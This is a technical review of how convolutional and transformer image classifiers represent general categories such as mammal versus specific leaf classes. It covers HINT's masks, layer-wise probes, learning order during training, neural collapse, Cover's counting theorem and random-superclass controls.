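Wang and colleagues also compare HINT with methods designed for locating objects. On CUB-200-2011, the best of these reached 73.7% with ResNet-50, below HINT's 80.2%, but they did better than HINT with VGG-16 and Inception v3. Unlike HINT, those methods had the advantage of further training on the bird photographs.

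On ImageNet, the *whole* classifier with 80% of the neurons reached 62.6% in VGG-16, 70.7% in ResNet-50 and 58.7% in Inception v3. The best competing results were 52.0%, 54.5% and 55.2%. Wang and colleagues write that HINT outperforms all existing methods here, though with Inception v3 it does so only when it uses 80% of the neurons. The competitors' figures also appear to come from a harder task, in which a box counts only if the network predicts the correct leaf class. The *whole* classifier doesn't have to predict a leaf class, so HINT's lead is probably smaller than it looks.

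### Classifiers on other concepts' photographs

A classifier that marks the main object, whatever it is, could also produce a mask on a mammal. To test for this, Wang and colleagues ran two classifiers from features.30 on photographs of different concepts. Many ImageNet photographs have no boxes, so they used the network's saliency map as the true outline. The last column gives Spearman's rank correlation between the classifier's ordering of the positions and the saliency map's. On this measure, a mask doesn't score higher just for being large.

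| Classifier | Photographs | Pointing game | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *whole* | whole | 88.0% | 52.2% |
| *whole* | animal | 81.9% | 62.8% |
| *whole* | mammal | 77.7% | 63.4% |
| *whole* | bird | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| *whole* | reptile | 68.5% | 56.3% |
| *whole* | plant | 60.4% | 37.9% |
| *whole* | person | 34.0% | 32.0% |
| *mammal* | mammal | 76.4% | 59.8% |
| *mammal* | person | 8.8% | 6.4% |
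| *mammal* | plant | 3.6% | 9.3% |

The *mammal* classifier responds little to people and plants, so it doesn't simply detect the main object in an image. This is the most useful result of the test, but people and plants are easy cases. Both were very probably among the negatives in training, and flowers such as daisies look very unlike mammals. Birds and reptiles would have been a harder test, but Wang and colleagues give no figures for them.

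The paper concludes that the classifier for *whole* can locate all the concept's members. That overstates how well it locates people, since it covers only about a third of the region, probably because ImageNet has so few classes of people for it to learn from.

The 88.0% for *whole* is puzzling because it is higher than the figures for all three groups that make up *whole* in Wang and colleagues' hierarchy, which are animals (81.9%), people (34.0%) and plants (60.4%). Unless the samples differed, the *whole* photographs must include something else, perhaps manufactured objects, which WordNet also places under *whole*.

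The test is partly circular because HINT uses saliency maps to choose the responsible regions that its classifiers learn to tell from other positions. The high scores therefore show mainly that a linear classifier can reproduce the maps. If the maps had highlighted dog collars, a classifier that marked collars would score well. The low scores for people and plants are less affected, because a classifier can't avoid those regions just by reproducing the maps.

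On photographs of mammals, the table shows the *whole* classifier covering 77.7% of the salient region and the *mammal* classifier 76.4%, which is almost no difference. The masks for *whole* could still be larger, because this measure doesn't count anything outside the salient region, such as the legs and tail. But Wang and colleagues' main quantitative support for larger masks is their test on PASCAL VOC 2007, where they scored each classifier on its own target. Those targets, birds and the objects under *whole*, differ in size and shape as well as in concept level. Running both classifiers on the same outlined birds and reporting the mask areas would give much stronger evidence.

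### Photographs altered to look like birds

Wang and colleagues also used masks to study adversarial attacks, which are small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels that make a network give a wrong answer. They altered 300 photographs of things other than birds so that VGG-19 classified them as birds, then ran the *bird* classifier on the altered images. On a coffee mug with mostly round shapes, the classifier marked the only pointed one. They inspected the marked regions by eye, found pointed shapes in most of them, and concluded that some attacks exploit parts of the image that already resemble the target.

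To test this, they trained a new classifier on the marked regions and used it to locate real birds. It reached 64.3%, compared with 70.1% for the original *bird* classifier. They take the small difference to confirm that the regions contain bird-like features.

The difference would probably be small even if the pointed shapes played no part. The original classifier selected the new one's training examples, so the new one largely learned to imitate it. A linear classifier trained on another linear classifier's labels will end up with nearly the same boundary, given enough varied activation vectors, whatever those vectors represent. The obvious control is to repeat the procedure on the unattacked versions of the 300 photographs, taking the positions with the highest *bird* confidence. If the resulting classifier also located about 64% of birds, the test would provide no evidence about attacks.

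Visual inspection has a similar weakness, because most photographs contain a corner or a tip somewhere. Raters could compare the classifier's regions with random regions of the same size, without knowing which were which. A simpler and more convincing observation comes from a lion photograph altered to look like a bird. The *mammal* classifier still highlighted most of the face, much as it did before the attack. In that photograph, at least, the attack added evidence for *bird* without removing the evidence for *mammal*.

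### Heatmaps and label levels in newer networks

A vision transformer divides a photograph into patches and computes an activation vector, called a token, for each patch at every layer. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a standard photograph gives 14 by 14 tokens, so HINT's classifiers could produce masks on the same grid as in VGG-19. But the tokens exchange information across the whole picture in every layer, so a token's position is a less reliable guide to what its vector represents than it is in VGG-19.

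Studies of label levels in newer networks have mostly compared heatmaps. A popular method is Grad-CAM, a version of CAM that weights the channels by the gradient of the class score. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews its adaptations to transformers and finds that some score the importance of each patch, while others show attention from the classification token or the activations themselves. The heatmaps look similar even though they measure different things. In models that combine images and text, a map for the word "dog" also means something different from a map for a class label. Comparing maps for *husky* and *animal* is therefore informative only if both come from the same method.

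Park, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification*, used Grad-CAM on an existing network trained to predict both a general and a specific label. In one photograph of a bird, the map for the general label covered the whole animal and the map for the specific label lay on its leg, as one would expect from HINT. In another photograph, the general map lay on a bicycle and the network answered *motor vehicle*, while the specific map lay on a feather boa, which the network named correctly. The two maps can therefore fall on different objects, a case that HINT's account of wholes and parts doesn't cover.

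Park and colleagues then built a transformer, H-CAST, that prevents such conflicts. It starts from small segments of similar colour and merges them in stages, for instance from 32 segments to 8. They trained it to predict the specific label from the smaller segments and the general label from the merged ones. The share of photographs it labelled correctly at every level was 3 to 10 percentage points higher than for other transformers. This gain shows that building general regions from specific ones is useful for classification. Because the design imposes this arrangement, the gain isn't evidence that a transformer trained only on leaf classes would develop it.

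The pattern of wholes and parts also doesn't appear in every network trained on several levels. *Label Relation Graphs Enhanced Hierarchical Residual Network for Hierarchical Multi-Granularity Classification* (2022) shows Grad-CAM maps for two species of wren at the levels of order, family and species. The maps highlight the head at all three levels. The order map also highlights the legs, the family map adds feathers on the wing and tail, and the species map also includes feathers. Two species are a tiny sample, but the most general label doesn't highlight the whole bird in these maps.

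## Where in the network and when in training superclasses appear

HINT's *mammal* classifier fails in the first third of VGG-19 and works well towards the end. Wang and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.04 on features.10, the fifth convolutional layer, and about 0.8 on features.30. They also ran *mammal* classifiers from seven layers on photographs of mammals and compared the masks with the network's saliency map. The second column gives the width of the area of the photograph that affects one activation vector, which follows from VGG-19's filter sizes.

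| Layer | Window (pixels) | Pointing game | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| features.2 | 5 | 11.7% | 4.9% |
| features.7 | 14 | 13.0% | 13.7% |
| features.10 | 24 | 28.7% | 30.5% |
| features.14 | 40 | 35.1% | 34.5% |
| features.20 | 68 | 58.4% | 45.3% |
| features.25 | 116 | 67.8% | 51.7% |
| features.30 | 188 | 76.4% | 59.8% |

Part of the rise may simply come from the larger windows in later layers. HINT judges each position separately, and at features.10 each position covers a window of 24 pixels in a photograph 224 pixels wide, enough to show a tuft of fur or perhaps an eye. A person would often fail to recognise a mammal from such a patch too. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network can't yet recognise mammals at this layer, but the layer as a whole might still contain the information, spread over many positions, where only a classifier that combines positions could find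 it.

The F1 score of 0.04 also makes the classifier look worse than it was. If its precision was between 10% and 100%, this score means it found only 2 to 3% of the mammal vectors, which is typical of a classifier with weak evidence and mostly negative training examples. But it ranked the positions better than chance, with a rank correlation of 30.5%, so a lower cut-off might well have raised the F1 score.

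The saliency maps are also an awkward standard. They come from the hidden layer, so the target probably changes between rows of the table. Wang and colleagues give no scores by layer for a more specific concept, so it is unclear whether *mammal* becomes readable before or after *husky*.

### Large groups in early layers

Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, compared general and specific categories directly, starting from confusion matrices, which count how often a network mistakes each class for each other class. When they sorted the 1,000 leaf classes by similarity, more than 98% of the errors fell into two blocks, one for natural objects and one for manufactured ones. About half would fall into these blocks by chance, since manufactured objects make up 52% of the classes. Sorting by similarity favours such blocks, but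 ordering the classes as in WordNet gave the same grouping.

They then trained a linear classifier on each layer of AlexNet. They report that early layers separate the largest groups almost as well as the output does, and that finer groups need deeper layers. They give no layer-by-layer figures for this.

Malashin and colleagues do report figures, which point to a different conclusion. They divided ImageNet into 398 classes of animals, 522 of manufactured objects and 80 others, then trained linear probes on the successive stages of ResNet-18. One set of probes learned the three superclasses directly, while the other learned the 1,000 leaf classes and was scored as correct whenever the predicted class belonged to the right superclass.

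| Where the probe reads | Trained on 3 superclasses | Trained on 1,000 leaf classes |
|---|---|---|
| stage 1 | 70.4% | 73.2% |
| stage 2 | 77.9% | 79.6% |
| stage 3 | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| stage 4 | 93.4% | 95.5% |
| output scores | 92.6% | 95.8% |

The best probe on the first stage is wrong on 27% of the photographs, compared with 4% at the output. The first stage still contains useful information, since always answering "manufactured object" would be wrong 48% of the time. Malashin and colleagues found no intermediate layer in any of their networks that matched the top layer on superclasses.

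Some of the disagreement may come from the measure. Alsallakh and colleagues coloured each group by its recall, so a classifier that labelled everything a manufactured object would score 100% for that group. Malashin and colleagues trained their probes on only ten photographs per class. They found that probes trained on the full training set did better, but the pattern across layers stayed the same. On balance, their result is more convincing because readers can check the numbers.

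General categories are easier to detect in early layers than specific ones. After the first block of ResNet-50, Alain and Bengio's probes for leaf classes had only about 9% of the accuracy they reached after the last block. In ResNet-18, the better first-stage probe is 21 points above the 52% baseline and the output is 44 points above it, so the first stage already provides almost half of the final gain. The networks and probes differ, but the gap is wide. A rough animal detector can be built from early layers, though a good one needs nearly the whole network.

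A specific category can also become readable earlier in the network than a general one. Alsallakh and colleagues found that GoogLeNet classifies simple classes such as "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar" more accurately from its intermediate layers than from its output. Ping-pong balls all look like white discs, whereas *animal* covers members as different as snails and flamingos. How early a category becomes readable therefore depends on how varied its members look, as well as on its place in WordNet.

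In the table from Malashin and colleagues, probes trained on 1,000 leaf classes beat probes trained on the three superclasses in every row, although the test scores only the superclass. They attribute this to a regularising effect. Another likely reason is that the leaf-class probe picks the highest of 1,000 linear scores, so its boundary around *animal* can bend around several clusters, while the boundary of a single linear classifier like HINT's cannot bend.

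#### Neurons for a group of classes

Alsallakh and colleagues also looked for single neurons that respond to a whole group of classes. They summed each neuron's responses over all positions in a photograph. The neuron's score for a group is $s_{\text{in}}/s_{\text{out}}$, where $s_{\text{in}}$ is the lower quartile of these totals for photographs in the group and $s_{\text{out}}$ is the upper quartile for all other photographs. A score above 1 means that at least three quarters of the group's photographs activate the neuron more than three quarters of all other photographs do.

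The researchers found no neuron specific to wheeled vehicles in an early layer of GoogLeNet, but they found several in a later layer. Some of these also responded strongly to mammals, apparently because they detect a pose that vehicles and mammals share. The researchers found no neuron that clearly separated *devices* from other classes, and they suggest this is because devices look too different from each other. The features that defined groups were mostly shapes, poses and backgrounds. Backgrounds matter for fish, for example, so a layer that separates fish from other animals may be detecting water.

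### Transformers layer by layer

Malashin and colleagues ran the same kind of probe on the classification token of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. This token is an extra vector that collects information from the image patches, and the network uses it to predict the class. Probe accuracy rose towards the output for both leaf classes and superclasses. In the first layers, however, accuracy was higher early in training than at the end. Malashin and colleagues suggest that training removes excess information from the token.

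The class token is a poor guide to what the first layers contain, because it starts with the same value for every photograph and takes several layers to gather much information about the image. Probes on the patch tokens might detect animals in earlier layers. However, probes on the average of all tokens did considerably worse than probes on the class token in the same study.

*From Colors to Classes* (2025) labels the neurons of several vision transformers instead of training probes. Colours are the most common category in the first layer and have almost disappeared by the last, where objects, machines and organisms dominate. This matches what is generally found in convolutional networks, but the categories are too broad to show whether general concepts appear in earlier layers than specific ones, since a husky neuron and an animal neuron would both count as organisms.

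Models that answer questions about pictures have further stages after the image network. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) probes three points in Qwen-2.5VL-7B: the output of the image encoder, the output of the component that passes image features to the language model, and the language model's last layer. It trains a separate linear classifier for each level of a taxonomy. At the most specific level of a plant collection, with 4,271 classes, the probe reached 65% accuracy, compared with about 0.02% for random guessing. The model's own answers fell further behind the probes as the categories became more specific. The model can therefore misidentify a species even when a linear classifier can identify it from the image features.

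*Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders to look for WordNet groups in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features.

### How one layer's concepts feed the next

Probes measure each layer separately, so they don't show whether a later concept is built from an earlier one. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis measured such links in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* by extending TCAV. For one leaf class, they divided the photographs into segments according to the network's own features, clustered the segments in each layer, and treated each cluster centre as a concept.

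To link a concept in layer $j$ to a concept in a later layer $l$, they train a linear classifier to separate the earlier concept's segments from random pictures, which gives a direction $v$. They then test whether a small push along $v$ brings the later layer's activation closer to the later concept's centre $q_l$:

$$S(x) = -\nabla \,\bigl\| f_l(f_j(x)) - q_l \bigr\| \cdot v.$$

The strength of the link is the share of the later concept's segments for which $S(x)$ is positive. (The paper prints the formula without the minus sign, but the distance has to fall if the activation moves closer.)

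In the three networks analysed at every layer, the number of concepts per class peaked at around 20, about a third of the way through. It fell to about two in the last layer, typically one for the object and one for the background. In GoogLeNet, the late bird concepts for the class "jay" built on bird parts, branches and background from the previous layer. The last layer had separate concepts for blue jays and other jays, which share a label.

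The hierarchy in these results consists of parts and wholes. A wheel and a stretch of asphalt combine into "wheel on the road", which differs from a category hierarchy, where a husky is a kind of dog. Kowal and colleagues discover the concepts one class at a time, so *mammal* cannot appear among them. Running the method on photographs pooled from many mammal classes might show whether later layers form a common mammal concept or represent each species separately.

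### Superclasses in the first epochs

Networks also seem to learn general categories before specific ones. Alsallakh and colleagues saved AlexNet's confusion matrix after each epoch (one pass through the training photographs). After the first epoch, most confusions were already between classes in the same broad group, either natural or manufactured objects. After the second, smaller groups had begun to separate.

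Malashin and colleagues turned this observation into a measurement. They don't need a probe for it. If the network answers "malamute" for a husky, the answer is wrong as a leaf class but correct as *animal*. Write $\hat f_H(x)$ for the leaf class that the network predicts and $T$ for the function that looks up a leaf class's superclass. The predicted superclass is then

$$\hat f_S(x) = T(\hat f_H(x)).$$

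They compare the real superclasses with random ones, groups of leaf classes of the same sizes drawn at random. Random groups matter because any division into three is easier than a division into 1,000. If $a$ is the accuracy on leaf classes and $p_r$ is the share of photographs in random group $r$, the expected accuracy on random groups is

$$A_{\text{random}} = a + (1-a)\,q, \qquad q = \sum_r p_r^2.$$

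The first term covers photographs that the network assigns to the correct leaf class. The second covers those it assigns to a wrong leaf class that is in the correct group by chance. For groups of 522, 398 and 80 classes, $q$ is 0.44.

| Network | Leaf classes | 3 superclasses | 3 random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0% | 97.7% | 87.6% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 96.3% | 83% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.6% | 97.1% | 86.3% |
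| MobileNet-V3 | 75.6% | 97.2% | 86.3% |

At the end of training, about 89% of ResNet-50's wrong leaf-class predictions are still in the right superclass, compared with 44% expected by chance. Networks differ in how well they learn these general categories. ResNet-50, the larger network, makes 38% fewer superclass errors than ResNet-18 and 30% fewer leaf-class errors.

To compare speeds, Malashin and colleagues divide the accuracy after epoch $t$ by the highest accuracy reached during training:

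$$A_R(t) = \frac{A(t)}{\max_{t'} A(t')}.$$

This ratio favours groups that are easy to guess, so they also subtract the accuracy $B$ of guessing from both parts:

$$G_R(t) = \frac{A(t) - B}{\max_{t'} A(t') - B}.$$

For random groups, $B$ equals $q$. Substituting the expression for $A_{\text{random}}$ cancels $q$, leaving the leaf accuracy at epoch $t$ divided by its maximum. Random groups therefore improve at exactly the same relative rate as leaf classes, so any lead of the real superclasses must come from how their classes are grouped.

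The lead is large. ResNet-50, which they trained for 200 epochs, reached 95% of its final accuracy after 6 epochs on the three superclasses and after 64 on random groups. ViT-B/16 and MobileNet-V3 also improved faster on real superclasses in the first epochs. In a further test on animal photographs alone, Malashin and colleagues varied the number of groups:

| Groups of animals | Epochs to 95%, random groups | Epochs to 95%, real groups | Random divided by real |
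|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46 | 6 | 7.7 |
| 3 | 96 | 12 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 105 | 13 | 8.1 |
| 7 | 109 | 20 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 114 | 25 | 4.6 |
| 18 | 114 | 48 | 2.4 |

Networks learn a real division into two groups almost eight times as fast as a random one, but a real division into 18 groups (such as reptiles, terriers and domestic cats) only about twice as fast. They thus learn the most general groups first and gradually move to more specific ones. Real groups were also learned faster in a 72-way division taken straight from one level of WordNet, where ResNet-50 needed 31 epochs for the real groups and 114 for the random ones.

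Networks make most of their progress on superclasses early in training, but the last errors take as long to disappear as they do for leaf classes. When ResNet-50 reaches 95% of its final accuracy on the three superclasses, it is 92.8% accurate, so its error rate is still 7.2%, three times the final 2.3%. Malashin and colleagues plotted the remaining error relative to the final error. On this measure, superclasses started out much worse than leaf classes but followed the same course after 10 to 20 epochs.

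Outside ImageNet, the effect also appeared, more weakly, in ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, grouped into 20 superclasses of only five classes each. Some of these divisions are arbitrary, such as the two separate superclasses of vehicles. The effect also appeared in BERT, a language model that Malashin and colleagues trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes.

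#### Two explanations that failed

Malashin and colleagues tested whether early layers supply the general categories and later layers add the specific ones, and found no support for this. At every ResNet-50 checkpoint they examined, probes on the later layers did better on both superclasses and leaf classes. The hypothesis is a natural inference from Alsallakh and colleagues' observation that neurons in AlexNet's early layers settle within the first two epochs, while deeper layers keep changing.

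They also tested whether general categories depend on coarse outlines, which networks may learn before fine detail. If so, blurring the test photographs should do less damage to an early checkpoint than to a late one. They found no such difference between epochs 10 and 195 of ResNet-50 or between epochs 5 and 140 of ViT-B/16.

Their explanation is that members of a superclass share features. A neuron that responds to fur is trained by every furry species, while one for the husky's face is trained mainly by huskies, so the fur neuron improves faster. This is plausible, and it predicts that larger superclasses are learned sooner, as the table shows. But they didn't track individual neurons, and the same pattern would arise if the differences between animals and machines were larger in the pictures.

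### Distances between classes

Accuracy only shows which side of a boundary a photograph falls on. Malashin and colleagues also asked whether classes that are close in WordNet are close in a hidden layer. They split the photographs of each class into two sets, $U^c$ and $V^c$. Their formula for the distance from class $c$ to class $c'$ is an integral over radii up to a maximum $R$, which simplifies to

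$$D_F(c,c') = \frac{1}{R}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{u \in U^{c}}\ \min\Bigl(R,\ \min_{v \in V^{c'}} \lVert u - v\rVert\Bigr).$$

The distance $D_F(c,c')$ is the average distance from each photograph of class $c$ to the nearest photograph of class $c'$. The WordNet distance $D_W(c,c')$ is the number of links on the shortest path between the two classes, so classes with the same parent are 2 apart. The final score is the linear correlation between $D_F$ and $D_W$ over all pairs of classes.

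In the upper layers of ResNet-50, this correlation rose quickly during the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the middle of training and then declined. Across the layers, it rose from 0.31 after the first stage to 0.44, 0.56 and finally 0.59 just before the output. With the distance between class averages instead, the correlation reached 0.62 by the third stage and stayed there. The taxonomy therefore appears in the distances well before the last layer, although a correlation of 0.6 accounts for only 36% of the variation in WordNet distance.

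Malashin and colleagues measure distances after compressing the activations to ten dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points together. They chose it after distances in the original space failed to show the growing separation between classes that they expected. This is a weakness because UMAP preserves small distances much better than large ones, and large distances separate mammals from vehicles. Repeating the analysis with angles between class averages in the original space would show how much of the 0.6 depends on UMAP.

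### Neural collapse

The decline late in training has a possible explanation in neural collapse, which Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It can appear when a network continues training after it classifies nearly all its training photographs correctly. It concerns the penultimate layer, whose activations feed the final linear classifier. As Malashin and colleagues explain, it has four parts:

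- The activations of all training photographs in a class converge to the class average.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart.
- The final classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's average.
- The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest average.

The second part removes the taxonomy. With $C$ classes, let $\mu_c$ be the average for class $c$, measured from the common centre and scaled to length 1. In the limit, every pair of different classes has the same cosine:

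$$\mu_c \cdot \mu_{c'} = -\frac{1}{C-1}.$$

For 1,000 classes this is about −0.001. All the distances $D_F$ between classes are then equal, so they no longer vary with WordNet. The husky is as far from the malamute as from the airliner, which fits a training penalty that is the same whether the network mistakes a husky for a malamute or for an airliner.

A linear classifier for *mammal* would still work perfectly. Let $M$ be the set of mammal classes, $m$ their number, and take the weights $w = \sum_{c \in M} \mu_c$. Then

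$$w \cdot \mu_k = \begin{cases} \dfrac{C-m}{C-1} & \text{if } k \text{ is a mammal class,}\\[2ex] -\dfrac{m}{C-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With 218 mammal classes, the scores are 0.78 for mammals and −0.22 for everything else. The calculation doesn't use the fact that the members of $M$ are mammals, so any 218 classes would give the same two scores. In a fully collapsed layer, a perfect *mammal* classifier would show only that the network distinguishes the leaf classes, which is why random superclasses are an important control for probes.

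Full collapse is rare in practice. Malashin and colleagues trained ResNet-152 for 350 epochs without the common precaution of altering the photographs between passes to make them harder to memorise. The network classified nearly 100% of its training photographs correctly and 65% of new ones, but the collapse was still only moderate. In maps of single photographs, the relations between classes seemed to have gone, but maps of the class averages still showed them, though fading, in the last epoch. They saw no collapse on new photographs, or on training photographs when they used the usual alterations.

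The ideal arrangement also requires enough neurons, because a thousand equally separated class averages need at least 999 dimensions. The penultimate layer of ResNet-152 has 2,048 neurons, but that of ResNet-18 has 512 and that of ViT-B/16 has 768, so neither of these smaller layers can reach the ideal arrangement for ImageNet.

Malashin and colleagues also calculated these properties for the three superclasses. Some appeared much earlier in training than they did for the leaf classes, which agrees with the accuracy curves. The equal spacing never appeared for the superclasses.

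### Choosing a layer and a checkpoint

HINT's scores by layer show that the late convolutional layers of a fully trained network are best for locating mammals in a photograph. A checkpoint from the middle of training is better for testing whether the network arranges classes as WordNet does, because the correlation peaks then. For ResNet-50, checkpoints after 1, 5, 20, 100 and 200 epochs would cover both the rise and the decline in correlation. Most published networks come only with their final weights, so getting intermediate checkpoints usually means training a network oneself.

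The penultimate layer is the riskiest place to look for a taxonomy, because collapse affects it most directly. HINT's features.30 is safer because two convolutional and three fully connected layers follow it. Those later layers can separate the leaf classes while features.30 keeps what huskies and malamutes share. HINT uses training photographs, on which any collapse would be strongest, so new photographs should better show how the network relates the classes.

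One could test whether general concepts can be read from earlier layers than specific ones by training classifiers for *animal*, *carnivore* and *husky* on every layer, each with its own random control. Averaging the activations over all positions would test early layers more fairly than using single positions, as HINT does. Plotting each classifier's gain over its control as a fraction of the gain at the last layer would put the three concepts on a common scale.

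### Training on superclass labels

The networks described so far were trained on specific labels and learned the general categories as a by-product. Alsallakh and colleagues added the general labels to AlexNet's training. They attached extra classifiers to its convolutional layers, with three broad groups for the first layer and more groups for later ones, and removed these classifiers after training. The correct class was missing from the network's top five answers for 13.0% of photographs, down from 19.6%, and its first answer was wrong for 34.3%, down from 42.6%.

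This is a big improvement for a network whose final form is unchanged. It isn't clear that the taxonomy caused it, because extra classifiers on early layers can speed up training whatever they predict. The published comparison is only with standard AlexNet, and a better control would have been the same extra classifiers with random groups. Malashin and colleagues report that when training combines penalties from several levels of the hierarchy, the general levels contribute significantly only in the early iterations. They suggest that this is why the best image classifiers don't use WordNet, since networks learn the relations anyway.

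The reverse experiment gives a network only the general labels and looks for the specific classes. Li, Jia and Wang (2016), in *Automatic Discoveries of Physical and Semantic Concepts via Association Priors*, did this with CIFAR-100. They trained on the 20 superclass labels alone, and gave the penultimate layer 100 neurons in 20 groups of five, one group per superclass. Within each group the neurons compete. If $a_i$ is the input to neuron $i$, its output is

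$$h_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{1 + \sum_{k} e^{a_k}},$$

where the sum runs over the five neurons of the group. Inputs of 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0 give outputs of 0.75, 0.10 and three times 0.04, so one neuron takes most of the activity. The strongest neuron in a group determines the score for its superclass.

After training, the researchers ran the test pictures through the network and labelled each neuron with the subclass that most often activated it more than the other four did. They then checked how often these labels were right.

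| Training on superclass labels | CIFAR-100 | Small ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| With competition | 44.0% | 35.4% |
| Without competition | 22.5% | 9.8% |
| Chance, as reported | 20.0% | 17.3% |

Li and colleagues conclude that competition makes neurons specialise in subclasses and that no subclass concepts emerge without it. The first conclusion is well supported, although the network was given the number of subclasses in each superclass. An AlexNet-style network trained on all 100 labels reached 50.3%.

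The described procedure alone can't produce these scores. The ImageNet subset has 10 superclasses containing 66 subclasses, with 50 test pictures per subclass. If every neuron is assigned its most frequent subclass, at least 500 of the 3,300 pictures must match, or 15.2%, but the published figure without competition is 9.8%. Perhaps a picture counted only if the network also chose the right superclass. In that case, the stated chance levels are too high, and the neurons match the subclasses better than they appear to in the table.

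The second conclusion is too strong. Without competition, one neuron can identify its superclass alone, and training doesn't reward the other four for dividing up the subclasses. Combinations of neurons may still encode the subclasses. A linear probe for the 100 subclasses on the layer below would have been the right test, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

*Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) argues that very general training objectives can produce representations similar to human ones. This similarity does not show how a network represents subclasses, since the network could group pictures much as people do without having a neuron for each kind of dog.

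If a network learned only the label *mammal* and trained until neural collapse was complete, every training photograph of a mammal would end up at the same point in the penultimate layer, and no classifier there could tell a dog from a whale. To find subclasses in such a network, researchers would therefore do better to probe an earlier layer or stop training before the network fits all its examples.

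## What a successful superclass classifier proves

A linear classifier that picks out mammals almost perfectly may have found something that mammals share inside the network. But it may also succeed because the network keeps its 1,000 leaf classes so far apart that a linear classifier could pick out any 218 of them, even an arbitrary group that includes huskies, teapots and airliners. Under full neural collapse, a perfect linear classifier exists for every possible group of classes. Real layers don't collapse fully, so the strength of this objection depends on how many groups a linear classifier can pick out in a layer of a given size.

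### Cover's count

Thomas Cover answered a version of this question in 1965. Replacing each leaf class with the average of its activation vectors gives $p = 1{,}000$ points in a space with one dimension per neuron. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to split these points into two groups. Let $C(p,N)$ be the number of these splits that a flat boundary through the origin can produce in $N$ dimensions. HINT's classifiers have this kind of boundary because they have no constant term.

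Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Take a separable split of $p$ points and add another point. If a separating boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so the old split produces two new ones. Otherwise it produces only one. The first case covers $C(p,N-1)$ splits, because forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension. Therefore

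$$C(p+1,N) = C(p,N) + C(p,N-1).$$

A single point can go on either side, so $C(1,N)=2$, and repeated substitution gives

$$C(p,N) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{k}.$$

For three points in a plane, this is $2(1+2) = 6$ of the 8 possible splits. Cover and Efron restate the result in terms of inequalities. There are $2^p$ ways to choose the signs of $p$ weighted sums, and exactly $C(p,N)$ of them have a solution.

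Dividing by $2^p$ gives the share of splits that are separable, which equals the probability of getting at most $N-1$ heads in $p-1$ tosses of a fair coin. For 512 neurons, that means at most 511 heads in 999 tosses. The expected number of heads is 499.5 with a standard deviation of 15.8, so the probability is 0.776. For 20 neurons, the probability of at most 19 heads is about $1.3 \times 10^{-261}$.

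| Neurons | Share of random splits that are separable |
|---|---|
| 20 | about $10^{-261}$ |
| 450 | 0.0008 |
| 500 | 0.50 |
| 512 | 0.78 |
| 550 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 or more | 1 |

The ResNet-50 layer that Wang and colleagues used has 1,024 neurons, so a linear classifier could separate the class averages in that layer no matter how one grouped the classes.

The figure of 0.78 for features.30 is less reliable because it assumes the points are in general position, meaning that any 512 or fewer of them are linearly independent. If 20 of the neurons were dead or exact combinations of others, only 492 dimensions would remain and the figure would fall to 0.31. A constant term acts as one more dimension and raises it to 0.80. Cover's count also weights all splits equally, and nearly all of them are close to 500 against 500, so it doesn't give the probability for groups of 218.

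The use of averages matters most. A boundary that barely separates 1,000 averages passes very close to many of them, so photographs of the same class will end up on both sides. A random group that is separable when only averages are used may therefore score poorly on real photographs. The objection applies fully only where the photographs of each class lie close to their average, as they do under neural collapse. At features.30 it is probably much weaker than 0.78 suggests.

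#### Why twenty neurons make a stronger test

With 20 neurons, joining an arbitrary half of the classes is practically impossible, even if researchers choose the neurons after seeing the labels and so have many chances to succeed. There are about $4 \times 10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 neurons from 512, and multiplying by that number still leaves the probability of success below $10^{-225}$.

We can't expect 20 neurons to separate the classes perfectly, but Cover's count also limits imperfect classifiers. Suppose we allow 200 of the 1,000 averages to be on the wrong side. Each perfectly separable split then also covers every split that differs from it in at most 200 classes. Even counting every choice of 20 neurons, this covers fewer than one in a billion of the possible splits. So if 20 neurons can divide the classes into two roughly equal groups with 80% of the averages on the right side,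 the grouping is almost certainly not arbitrary with respect to how the network represents the classes.

This reasoning works better for *animal*, which has 398 classes, than for *mammal*. A classifier that always answered "not a mammal" would be right for 782 of the 1,000 classes without using any neurons. For smaller groups, one has to measure how well the same classifier can recognise an arbitrary group of the same size.

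### Random superclasses

For *mammal*, this control trains a classifier on 218 leaf classes drawn at random. Training is exactly as for the mammals, with the same number of photographs, the same rule for negatives and a fresh selection of neurons. The process is repeated for perhaps a hundred random draws. If *mammal* scores 0.8 and the random groups score between 0.2 and 0.3, the network represents mammals as more alike than arbitrary classes. If the random groups reach 0.75, the classifier has mostly learned to combine separate classes.

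HINT also needs this control because its negatives include background, so a classifier for a random group of classes can score partly by distinguishing objects from lawn and sky. Wang and colleagues compared their chosen neurons with random neurons, which tests whether the ranking is any good, but they did not compare their concepts with random groups of classes.

Malashin and colleagues did use random groups, but on the network's final answers, not on a hidden layer. They tested BERT on encyclopedia entries from 14 classes in five groups, and report error rates of 0.37% for real groups and 0.48% for random ones. The gap is small because BERT rarely got the leaf class wrong, and a correct leaf class gives the correct group under any grouping. This control therefore becomes less useful on final answers as networks improve. A classifier limited to a few hidden neurons doesn't have that problem.

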